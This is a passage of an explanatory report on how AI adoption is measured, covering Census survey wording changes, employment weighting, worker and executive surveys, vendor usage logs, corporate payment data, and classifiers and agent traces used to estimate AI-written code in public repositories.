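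On 17 November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the national rate rose to 17.3%. Hardly any of that jump can be real growth, because the last reading under the old wording and the first under the new wording are only six weeks apart. They cover the two weeks to 5 October and the two weeks to 16 November. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted a trend of 4.4 points a year to the last part of the old series, which would add about half a point in six weeks.

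The figures since then form a new series, and the main objection to the change is that it cut off the trend from 2023 to 2025 just as it was getting interesting. Poleg estimates that growth had sped up from 1.2 points a year around August 2024. The rate rose by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the last year of the old series, and by 7.3 points, or 42%, in less than 11 months of the new one. Growth looks faster in points and slower in proportion, but neither comparison reliably shows whether it sped up again, because the two series measure different things.

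The old figures can't be joined to the new ones by multiplying them by about 1.7, the size of the jump, because the effect of the new question varies by sector. Allen calculates that the change raised the rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A factory that uses AI mostly in its office would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, whereas a consultancy would have answered yes to both because its office work is its service. The right multiplier therefore changes as AI spreads from one kind of firm to another.

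The case for the change is that the old question missed most office work. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that only 21% of EU firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it for marketing and sales, 31% for organising business processes and 23% for accounting. The old wording was also hard to interpret. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that a software company doesn't make "goods" the way a factory does, so it was unclear how one should answer. Ramp publishes a competing adoption figure based on its customers' payments (55.9% for September 2026, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026*, published that year), but its complaint about the wording is reasonable. The problem is worse for programmers outside the software industry, because a bank whose developers use a coding agent on an internal tool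 could honestly have answered no.

The reply justifies introducing the new question, but not dropping the old one immediately. In an earlier document on testing extra AI questions for the survey, the U.S. Census Bureau left the core questions unchanged and put the broader ones in a supplement. If the bureau had followed that plan for a few months, or kept asking part of each panel the old question, researchers could have measured the effect of the wording directly.

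### The latest rates

By the two weeks ending 4 October 2026, the share of US employer businesses using AI in any function had risen to 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that tabulates the Census results. Single rounds are noisy, so Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the last six of them by size of firm:

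| Employees | Share of firms using AI, average of six surveys to 4 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |

The smallest firms are slightly more likely to report using AI than those with five to 19 employees, even though a big firm has many more people whose AI use could lead it to answer yes.

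Software publishers belong to the Information sector, where the AI use rate was 39.7% in early May 2026, about twice the national average. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant change in the sector since December. The figure is a poor measure of AI use at software firms because the sector also includes film studios, broadcasters, newspapers and telephone companies. Firms that write custom software for clients are counted in professional services, alongside lawyers and accountants, and programmers at banks, shops and hospitals are counted in their employers' sectors.

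The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, noted that more than six in ten Information businesses were not using AI for any function under the November 2025 wording. This is compatible with JetBrains' finding that 90% of professional developers use agents weekly, because many firms in the sector employ no developers and a publisher with four staff counts as much as one with 40,000.

The closest thing to an official figure for AI use in software work comes from the supplement, a set of extra questions the bureau asked from November 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered the questions, which covered 15 business functions. Among the 18% of firms that used AI, 41% used it in IT, or roughly 7% of all firms. That 7% is only a loose measure of AI use in software work, because IT includes help desks and network maintenance as well as programming.

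Businesses' own forecasts of their AI use have become quite accurate. A Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, summarised by TechInformed, compared expected use with actual use six months later. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI by spring, and just over 21% then reported that they were. This makes careless answering less likely, though the figures would match just as well if managers misread the question the same way both times.

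The wording changed again on 19 October 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the bureau now asks whether firms use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the word usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A manager who reads it that way could answer no even if everyone in the office uses chatbots.

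The national rate has hardly moved so far, from 24.2% in the first round with the new term to 25.0% in the next. Managers seem less sure of their answers. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) gives the share who don't know as 13.9%, compared with 10% to 11% at the end of 2025, but nobody has established that the new name is the reason. The bureau also rewrote its examples of use at the same time and added coding to the list. Reminding respondents about coding could raise the rate while the odd name lowers it, so a steady total is weak evidence that the rewording did not distort the results.

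### Why 18% of firms can be 32% by employment

*Employment weighting* counts each firm in proportion to its number of employees. Suppose an economy has two firms, one with 90 employees that uses AI and one with 10 that doesn't. Half of the firms use AI, so the firm-weighted rate is 50%. The employment-weighted rate is 90%, because 90 of the 100 employees work at a firm that uses AI. If only six people at the larger firm use an AI tool, the share of workers who use AI is 6%.

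Measured AI adoption in the US is higher when firms are weighted by employment, because the largest firms are the most likely to use AI and employ most workers. In Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but only about 27% of jobs, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and 56% of jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment.

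Weighting each group's rate in the table by firm size by its share of jobs gives a rough update of about 34% for the 12 weeks to early October 2026, compared with about 23% when every firm counts equally. The 34% is probably too low. Early in 2026, roughly 30% of firms in the largest group, those with 250 or more employees, reported using AI, and the other groups reported less. The same method would therefore have given under 30%, but the Census authors' own figure was 32%. The largest firms within the top group must use AI more than the others in it.

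Weighting firms by employment is often better for estimating how many workers AI might reach. It does not measure how many workers AI has reached, and it magnifies the problem that arises when one team's answer represents a whole company.

### Asking workers and executives

Economists also survey workers directly through the Real-Time Population Survey, which has asked 5,000 to 6,000 people about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video) every quarter since August 2024. Its core question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In November 2025, 40.7% of the workforce said yes. A smaller share, 35.2%, had used it for work in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day.

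More recently, the think tank Equitable Growth put the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs at 45%, up from 33%. It published *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which examines the tasks people use the technology for and was written by a team that includes the survey's designers. The Census Bureau has also begun asking workers about AI on the job, in a March 2026 household survey (Route Fifty, *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count*, 2026).

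The Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs, goes to senior executives. In November 2025 it asked them which of seven kinds of AI their firms used, and 1,032 replied. The results for all three surveys around the end of 2025 are:

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey | Someone at the firm | Firms using AI in any function | 18% |
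| Census supplement | Someone at the firm | The same, by employment | 32% |
| Census supplement | Someone at the firm | Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks, by employment | 41% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Workers using generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Firms using large language models, by employment | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Firms using any of seven kinds of AI, by employment | 78% |

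Allen attributes most of the spread to whom each survey samples and what it counts. In the supplement, which came out a month after Allen's note, weighting by employment instead of by firm raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%. That accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the lowest and highest rows, or less than a quarter.

The wording of the question accounts for more of the gap between the two surveys. Executives ticked items on a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing. Counting the whole list gives a result 24 points higher than counting only language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding agents. The Census question also mentions machine learning, but only as an example in brackets, and people report more when they have a list to work through.

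That leaves a 22-point gap between the executives' 54% for language models and the Census supplement's 32% for AI of any kind. The gap most likely arises because different people answered the two surveys. An executive may know about projects that the person filling in a government form does not. Allen also suggests that senior leaders now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, which would push the executives' figure up. Neither effect has been quantified. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that they used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

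The size of the firms sampled can't fully explain the gaps in other comparisons either. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites research that contrasts a Census figure of about 9% with 72% from the consultancy McKinsey, and attributes the gap to the many large corporations in McKinsey's sample. But even among firms with 250 or more employees, and under the broader question, the Census rate had reached only 40.7% by October 2026.

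The two 41% figures in the table conflict because they measure different things. The Census supplement found that 41% of employees work at firms where some workers use AI in their tasks, while the Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers use generative AI themselves. Both can hold only if nearly everyone at the firms in the Census figure uses it, including drivers and cleaners. If only the 35% of workers who used it in the previous week are counted, about 86% of the staff at those firms would still have to be users.

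The Census frame leaves out government workers and the self-employed, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two surveys. Either the people who answer for firms don't know about much of their colleagues' AI use, or the worker survey attracts a disproportionate share of AI users. Allen doubts that use without managers' knowledge is still a major cause of the differences, given how much AI use executives report. The supplement suggests such use matters more than Allen thinks, at least for whoever fills in the Census form. It found that workers use AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, five percentage points more than the share that use it in a business function.

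Worker surveys are also better suited to studying programmers. In late 2025, 70% of workers in the Information sector used generative AI for their jobs, while only 37% of the sector's firms reported using any AI.

### Does the European pattern carry over?

Researchers writing for the St. Louis Fed wanted to know why 35% to 40% of American workers said they used AI while the old Census question found it at only 5% to 7% of firms. Three of them also designed the AI questions in the Real-Time Population Survey. The researchers compared the Census survey with its European counterpart, which covers 32 countries. The European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks firms whether they use any of them and for what purposes.

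On average, the share of European firms that use AI for any purpose is five times the share that use it in producing goods or services, and countries that are high on one measure tend to be high on the other. In the first quarter of 2025, about 7% of US firms used AI in production, compared with an EU average of about 4%. Only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the US. If the US followed the European pattern, about 34% of its firms would have used AI for any purpose, roughly the same share as in the Netherlands.

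The new Census wording tested this projection within months, and the measured rate was 17%. Comparing this with the projected 34% understates the projection's error, because the 34% is for early 2025. By October the production rate had reached 10%, and the authors acknowledge in a footnote that the European pattern would then imply 45.4%. The new Census figure is 1.7 times the old one, far less than five times.

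The pattern may not carry over, partly because the two production figures come from different kinds of question. European firms chose "production processes" from a list that also offered marketing, accounting and other purposes. American firms answered a single yes-or-no question with no separate place to report those other uses, so some probably counted a marketing chatbot as part of producing a service. The US production rate would then already include uses that European firms would have listed elsewhere, and multiplying it by five would count them again. The small jump in professional services in November 2025 fits this account, since office work is hardest to separate from the service sold in that sector.

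Another problem is that most European countries have production rates well below 10%, so a projection from 10% relies on data at the edge of the observed range or goes beyond it.

The authors attribute the shortfall to the new Census question, which they consider still too general. It gives only a few examples, so it will miss some uses that a list of eight technologies would bring to mind. They rule out the European survey's exclusion of firms with fewer than 10 employees as the cause, because dropping those firms from the Census data makes little difference. The "don't know" answers can't explain the shortfall either. If every manager who didn't know worked at a firm that used AI, the rate at the end of 2025 would still have been only about 28%.

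The supplement partly supports them. Taken at face value, its answers imply that between 23% and 41% of firms use AI in a business function or in workers' tasks. The upper limit assumes that no firm has both kinds of use. A rate of 34% is possible but would require surprisingly little overlap between the two, and 45% is above the upper limit. The supplement's employment-weighted figure of 32% is close to the projected 34% only by coincidence, because the European pattern is based on counting each firm once.

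## Usage records from tools and payments

Coding tools log each request as it arrives, and card companies log each charge. Usage records therefore don't depend on what one person at a firm knows about colleagues' work, as official surveys do, or on what programmers remember, as developer surveys do. The errors come in later, when the logs are turned into published percentages.

### From a log entry to a percentage

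Telemetry becomes a statistic in four steps. The software logs an *event*, such as a request to an agent, with the time and a few details. It ties the event to an account or a device so the company can count users. A program called a classifier sorts the event by type of task. An analyst then adds up the events over some period and divides by a total.

Staff can't read millions of transcripts, so companies usually have a language model classify them. For its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) has Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, including whether the person was working, studying or doing something personal.

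The rules for sorting users into categories matter as much as the labels on their requests. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for OpenAI. They labelled each Codex request and gave each user the label that appeared most often in the previous 30 days. Someone who made 11 requests for code and 10 for memos would count as a developer, but two more memo requests would change the category to "general knowledge worker". In a check against job titles at OpenAI, the method classed over 90% of engineers as developers. This suggests it works for clear cases, but doesn't show how well it classifies people such as an accountant who writes scripts.

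Usage figures also depend on which days are sampled. Personal conversations rise from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which covers its chatbot and Cowork, its agent for office work. Earlier editions used seven-day samples, so a public holiday during the sample could have lowered the share of work conversations. Anthropic now samples continuously.

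### Accounts, scripts and tokens

Suppose five programmers all use AI. One has a work account and a personal account with the same vendor, three share a single login, and the fifth uses a rival's tool. The vendor's records show three active users instead of five, because the second account adds one, the shared login removes two, and the programmer using the rival's tool isn't counted.

Suppose a vendor's four customers share three accounts and type 90 requests in a week, while a script that checks their code every night sends another 400 through one of the accounts. The vendor would record an average of 163 requests per account, but the average person typed about 22.

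Published studies can also count the same person more than once. The JetBrains study described below treats each device as one developer, so a person with a laptop and a desktop could count as two. Johnston and colleagues separate personal accounts from organisational ones, so a programmer with both would appear in both groups.

Automated calls are hard to identify because a script and a person can use the same account. One approach is to compare weekday and weekend use. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, finds that businesses' AI use holds steady from Monday to Friday and falls sharply at the weekend, as their card spending does. If a growing share of use came from agents working around the clock without direction, weekend use would be rising, and it isn't. Stevens concludes that people still direct most of the AI use that businesses pay for. This is good evidence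 against large numbers of agents running unattended, but weaker evidence about automation in general. A program that automatically reviews every code change, for example, also runs less at weekends, because programmers make fewer changes then.

Vendors often measure intensity in *tokens*, the units of text, often parts of words, that a model processes and that customers pay for. Tokens are easy to count, but they don't measure how useful the work is. In Anthropic's June data, a conversation that built an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while an explanation used about a fifth as many. Measured in tokens, one app therefore counts as much as at least 15 explanations, even if one of those explanations saved a programmer a week. Token use rises only loosely with the pay of the occupation that usually does the task. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as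 much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about one twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks.

Token counts can also grow much faster than the amount of work people get done. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median researcher at the company used 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median rose to 27 times its earlier level in engineering and 13 times in the legal department. It is very unlikely that OpenAI's lawyers did 13 times as much legal work. An agent that fails three times before it succeeds generates tokens for all four attempts, and a report that nobody reads uses as many tokens as an equally long one that changes a decision.

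### Two years of editor logs

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public comparison of telemetry with programmers' own accounts. JetBrains staff and academics analysed 151,904,543 events logged in four of the company's code editors between October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, and October 2024. The events came from 800 devices that were active in both months.

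Half of the devices belonged to "AI users", who had used JetBrains AI Assistant, the company's own tool, at least once in every month from April to October 2024. The other half had never used it in the two years studied. The study shows how the two groups' habits changed, but it can't provide an adoption rate because the researchers chose the even split.

The researchers chose one countable action to represent each of five aspects of programming and estimated how its monthly count per device changed over time. They also surveyed 62 professionals about whether each aspect had increased or decreased since they started using AI, then interviewed five of them.

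| Aspect | What the logs counted | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, non-users | Survey: increased / no change / decreased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82% / 15% / 3% |
| Code quality | Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 | 48% / 42% / 10% |
| Editing | Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 | 44% / 50% / 6% |
| Reuse | Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37% / 44% / 19% |
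| Context switching | Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 26% / 53% / 21% |

After two years, these trends add up to about 14,000 more typed characters a month for an AI user and 1,800 for a non-user.

The logs and the survey match best on productivity, since most respondents felt a gain and AI users typed much more. They match less well on context switching. In the logs, AI users returned to the editor from other windows increasingly often and non-users less and less, but over half of the respondents had noticed no change and the rest split almost evenly. Half also saw no change in how much they edited their code, while deletions rose steeply in the logs. Some of that rise must come from typing more, since people who type more also correct more. But AI users added one deletion for about every six extra characters, compared with one for every ten among non-users, so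 they were probably also discarding more of what they wrote.

Sergeyuk and colleagues take these gaps as a sign that AI changes work in ways programmers don't notice. That is plausible, but the logs were anonymous and the survey respondents came from a separate JetBrains panel, so nobody could check a person's answers against that person's own record. The 62 respondents were what remained from 1,231 invitations, which went only to people who had already said they used AI.

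A bigger problem is that a programmer who used a rival's assistant every day would count as a non-user if they had never tried JetBrains' tool. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that anyone interested in AI inside the editor would have tried the built-in tool at least once, since it came with a free trial. Their own survey casts some doubt on that, as only 23 of its 62 AI users named JetBrains AI Assistant among their tools, against 42 for ChatGPT and 29 for GitHub Copilot. Some of the other 39 may have tried it and moved on, but any who had not could have been wrongly classed as non-users.

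The way the groups were chosen could also have exaggerated the difference in trends. AI users had to use their editors in each of the last months of the study. Non-users only had to do so in the first and last months, and the researchers entered zeros for months without activity. This raises the AI users' trend by an unknown amount, even if the assistant changed nothing. The researchers also point out that people who took up AI early may have been getting busier as programmers anyway.

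The logs end in October 2024, before coding agents were widely used. The number of characters typed was a reasonable proxy for output then. A programmer who now has an agent write most of their code could type less while producing more finished code.

### Coding in the vendors' records

The makers of AI models can see what people ask for, which keystroke logs from an editor don't show. Anthropic's June report, the latest edition of its index, classifies each conversation by what Claude mainly produced. Code and technical work, such as apps and scripts, made up about a sixth of conversations in the chatbot and Cowork. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude usage, although those occupations make up only 4% of US jobs.

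The sixth excludes Claude Code, the product programmers are most likely to use for coding, so it understates coding's share of Anthropic's total traffic. The 30% describes tasks, not users' jobs. Managers made up 23% of respondents to a survey linked to the usage data, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, so managers must be using Claude mostly for other work. Some of that work is probably coding. In a separate analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks almost as often as software engineers did. People also use Claude Code for tasks other than coding, such as writing blog posts.

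OpenAI's records lead to similar difficulties. Johnston and colleagues compared Codex with ChatGPT over the 28 days to 11 June 2026:

| Accounts | Active users who used Codex | Output tokens that came from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Both columns describe a shift from chatbots to agents, but for individuals the second figure is at least 16 times the first. The average individual Codex user generated at least 20 times as many tokens in Codex as the average active individual user generated in ChatGPT. In organisations the ratio was about 10. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of individual Codex users had delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated those hours from a 0.1% random sample of individual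 users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their requests. Programmers who protect their employer's code are probably less likely to agree.

Each company also leaves out some of its own customers. Other software uses Anthropic's models through its API, and Anthropic counts only the calls it receives directly, not those that pass through a cloud provider. It also dropped people with fewer than five sessions from its analysis linking survey answers to usage. OpenAI's study covers personal plans, business plans and its own staff, so it misses programmers who use OpenAI's models through another company's editor.

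Even a complete and perfectly classified usage record would not give the share of programmers who use AI, because it shows coding as a share of the vendor's traffic rather than users as a share of all programmers. Suppose a vendor serves 50 out of 100 programmers, who each have 10 coding sessions a week, and its other customers have 500 sessions a week about other things. Coding is 50% of its traffic. A year later, 80 of the programmers are customers, still with 10 sessions each, but the other customers now have 3,200 sessions. Coding has fallen to 20% of the traffic, while the share of programmers using the tool has risen from 50% to 80%. Something like this may be happening with Codex, where the number of users outside software development is growing faster than the number of developers.

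### What payments reveal

Payment records cover many vendors at once, unlike any vendor's own logs. The best-known series is the Ramp AI Index, from a company that provides corporate cards and pays invoices for businesses. A firm counts as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* put the share of adopters at 50.4% in March 2026, up from 35% a year earlier. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) put it at 56.8% in October.

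In October, 44.8% of firms on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% of firms, or about half of those that paid for AI, paid both companies. Adding the two companies' customer counts would therefore count these firms twice.

Payment records are firmer evidence of spending than survey answers. They show who paid whom, when and how much, and some invoices separate chatbot subscriptions from API use. They don't show who used the product or whether anyone did, so a firm with one forgotten subscription counts as an adopter.

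Benaich puts the index's sample at more than 85,000 US businesses, all of which chose to use Ramp. Companies that switch to a newer payment service are probably quicker than average to buy other new software too. The Census survey comparison also suggests this, because Ramp's September figure was more than twice the Census rate for early October, even though a count of payments should be lower than a count of use, since some use is free. Some of that gap may also come from managers who don't know what their colleagues have bought. The sample's limits are easily omitted when others cite the figure. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, described it as "more than half of all businesses".

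Payment records can also undercount adoption because they miss free and bundled tools. Ramp acknowledges that it probably undercounts firms that get Gemini, Google's model, at no extra charge with their office software. In December 2025, only 4.3% of its customers paid Google for AI. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* notes that its payment data miss custom-built tools and AI features inside other products. For programmers, the missed tools could include an assistant that comes with a code editor the firm already pays for, or an open model running on a developer's own machine.

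JPMorganChase separates firms that have ever paid for AI from those paying now. If 20 firms subscribe in January, and in February 10 of them cancel and 15 others join, 35 firms have ever paid and 25 are paying now. The first number can never fall, even when firms cancel. Ramp's index counts firms paying now, so it is a better guide to whether firms keep paying.

Payments are more informative about how intensively firms use AI, and they vary widely. Kharazian reports that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, compared with $801 in the top 10% and $10,200 in the top 1%. The top 1% are mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical services firms, and they account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic.

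Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. This suggests that programming makes up most business spending on AI, but it doesn't show how many engineers use AI. Some of the money may also pay for models inside the products that engineers build, such as customer chatbots, rather than for tools that help them write code.

Falling prices weaken the link between spending and use. The average price per token fell 21% in a month, while token spending rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If that average applies to both companies, their customers used over a quarter more tokens than the month before, an increase barely visible in spending alone.

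*Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracks the revenue that nearly 20,000 AI businesses, including makers of coding assistants, earn through the payment company Stripe. Their combined revenue more than doubled in the year to 8 November 2026, but the typical business's revenue rose only 41%. The index excludes money these companies earn outside Stripe, and revenue can grow without new users if existing customers spend more.

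### $2,400 a day

The heaviest use on record is inside the AI laboratories. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The 90th percentile was above $7,000. A second report under the same main title, published on 18 November, put the October median at $2,400 a day. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

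At 21 working days a month, $2,400 a day comes to about $50,000 a month, roughly five times what the top 1% of firms on Ramp spend per employee and about 3,000 times what the median firm spends. A fourfold rise in two months also fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

The dollar figures use list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay for its own models. Its staff face no limit on how much they use, whereas an ordinary firm that had to pay would probably stop much sooner. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build its computer systems. The September report covers most but not all of their use, so in that respect its figures are slightly low.

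Another measure of adoption is how long agents run. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of 6 to 1 at Anthropic in the same month for agents that staff work with interactively. The two ratios cover different staff and different kinds of agent, so they don't show that Anthropic uses agents twice as heavily as OpenAI does.

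An hour of agent time is also a poor proxy for an hour of human work. Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. At OpenAI, agents working alone failed at three quarters of the tasks that involved writing code for running its models, although they handled 79% of the checks on training runs. Failed attempts also use tokens and running time, which are included in the totals.

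## Traces of AI in code repositories

Vendors keep their logs private, but much of the world's code is public, along with its full change history. Researchers use that history to estimate AI use in two ways. Some train a classifier to predict from the code whether a person or a model wrote it. Others search for the attribution traces that AI tools leave alongside the code.

### Training a classifier on matched code

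The best-known classifier study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), estimated that by December 2024 AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) that US contributors added to public projects on GitHub. The team counted a function only when a commit had changed more than 80% of its lines, so the estimate leaves out small edits to existing code.

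A classifier needs labelled examples, but ordinary code isn't labelled as written by a person or by AI. The team took Python functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. Because coding style changes over time, they added later functions from two published sets of programming exercises, for a total of 4,000 functions written by people. For each function, a language model wrote an English description that included its inputs and outputs, and a second model wrote a new function from the description alone.

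Each human function therefore had an AI counterpart that did roughly the same job. Without this matching, the classifier might have scored well by telling subjects apart rather than authors, for example if most of the human examples were web servers and most of the AI examples were sorting exercises. The team separated describing the code from writing it because a single model doing both can carry features of the original into its copy.

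The classifier is GraphCodeBERT, an existing model of code, with an added layer that gives the probability that AI wrote a function. The team trained it on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. Given a randomly chosen AI-written function and a randomly chosen human-written one, the classifier gave the AI-written function the higher probability about 96% of the time.

The team then ran it on 31 million functions. They covered all the developers who gave a US location on their GitHub profiles, and samples of 2,000 programmers a year in each of five other countries. The journal *Science* published a revised version in January 2026, and Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a news release from the institute that led the study, gives the revised shares by country:

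| Country | First version, 2025 | Published version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% | 29% |
| Germany | 24.3% | 23% |
| France | 23.2% | 24% |
| India | 21.6% | 20% |
| Russia | 15.4% | 15% |
| China | 11.7% | 12% |

The shares barely changed, although the number of developers fell from about 200,000 to 160,097. Other results changed more. The estimated increase in programmers' output rose from 2.4% to 3.6%, which also raised the team's estimate of its dollar value. The share of AI code fell from 41% to 37% among newcomers to GitHub and from 28% to 27% among the most experienced users.

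In the abstract of the published version, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) state that AI "currently" writes 29% of US Python functions, but their data stop around the end of 2024. Coding agents had hardly begun to spread then, so the figure describes a period when programmers mostly copied from chatbots or accepted suggestions in an editor. The institute's headline about "new software code" is also much broader than the evidence, which covers only Python in public projects. The team warns that its figure for China may be distorted because many Chinese programmers use a different site, Gitee.

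### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and both affect the estimated share. *Sensitivity* is the proportion of AI functions that it flags as AI. *Specificity* is the proportion of human functions that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged functions are a mixture of the AI functions it caught and the human functions it flagged by mistake:

observed = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

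Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. Daniotti and colleagues write it in different symbols and apply it to all their shares, using the error rates they measured on examples with known authors.

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 (rates invented for illustration) flags 300 of 1,000 functions. The formula gives an AI share of 0.25 / 0.80, or 31%. The classifier caught 266 of about 312 AI functions, missed 46, and wrongly flagged 34 of about 688 human functions. The misses and false alarms nearly cancel, so the correction is small. With a specificity of 0.90, the estimate is 0.20 / 0.75, or 27%, because about 73 of the 300 flagged functions would be human.

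The correction matters more when AI code is rare. An observed 8% becomes 4% at a specificity of 0.95 and about −3% at 0.90. A share cannot be negative, so such a result would mean that the assumed error rate is wrong for that code. The early part of the US series is a useful check because it starts near 0% in 2020. If the classifier had flagged far more human code that year than it did in testing, the corrected share would have been well above zero.

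No such check exists for 2024, because nobody knows the true share for that year. The classifier might flag more human functions from 2024 than from 2018 if human style has changed, for example because people have picked up habits from reading AI code. The formula would then count those functions as AI. The formula also assumes that each function is either human or AI, but many are a mixture.

### Why detectors age

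Daniotti and colleagues generated their AI examples with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. Programmers have since moved to newer models from several companies. If code from the newer models looks different, the classifier will miss more of it, and an analyst who still uses the old error rates won't notice the increase.

If a detector's sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.60 while the true share of AI code rises from 30% to 45%, and specificity stays at 0.95, the share of functions it flags rises only from 29% to just under 30%. An estimate corrected with the old sensitivity would rise from 30% to 31%, although the true share rose by 15 points.

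Retraining on code from current models would fix this for a while. Finding recent code known to be written by people is harder. Functions from 2018 were certainly written by people, but they are old, and anyone who wants human examples from 2026 has to trust programmers who say they didn't use AI.

Detectors can also fail badly on code that differs from their training examples. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested three existing detectors on 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and one solution from each of seven AI tools. Two of them, GPTSniffer and DetectCodeGPT, labelled almost every sample as AI. Their 50% accuracy came from getting nearly all the AI solutions right and nearly all the human ones wrong, not from random guessing. With sensitivity near 1 and specificity near 0, the denominator of the correction formula is close to zero, so the formula cannot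 recover the true share of AI code.

The result is relevant to the 29% because Daniotti's classifier is similar in design to GPTSniffer, although it uses a newer underlying model and its makers trained it on their own data. But Djire's test is small, and it is weaker evidence that detectors age than the paper's title suggests. Most of the seven tools are old. GPTSniffer failed even on code from ChatGPT, which it was built to detect, and it did so by flagging the human solutions as AI-written, an error that newer AI models can't have caused.

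Djire also asked eight general-purpose language models to judge the same code without training them for the task. The best, GPT-5 mini, was right 76% to 96% of the time, depending on which tool had written the AI samples. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 71% of the time when the samples came from ChatGPT and 33% when they came from Amazon's CodeWhisperer. The human solutions were the same in both tests, so a researcher correcting for these errors would need to know the mix of tools programmers use, which is one of the things the researcher is trying to measure.

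### Searching for the marks agents leave

Before agents, the only traces of AI in a project's history were usually those that programmers chose to write. *Developers and generative AI*, a study of projects on GitHub in January 2025, looked for developers who mentioned ChatGPT or Copilot in their commit messages, issues and pull requests (proposals to merge changes, which others can review first). Many agents, however, sign their work automatically.

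*Agentic Much?* relies on these marks. Robbes and colleagues compiled nearly 200 search rules for 63 agents, covering four kinds of trace:

- Files that configure or instruct an agent, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md, which many agents read.
- Commits that name an agent as author or co-author.
- Branches (separate lines of work in a project) whose names follow an agent's convention, such as "copilot/fix-" followed by a topic.
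- Labels on pull requests that name an agent.

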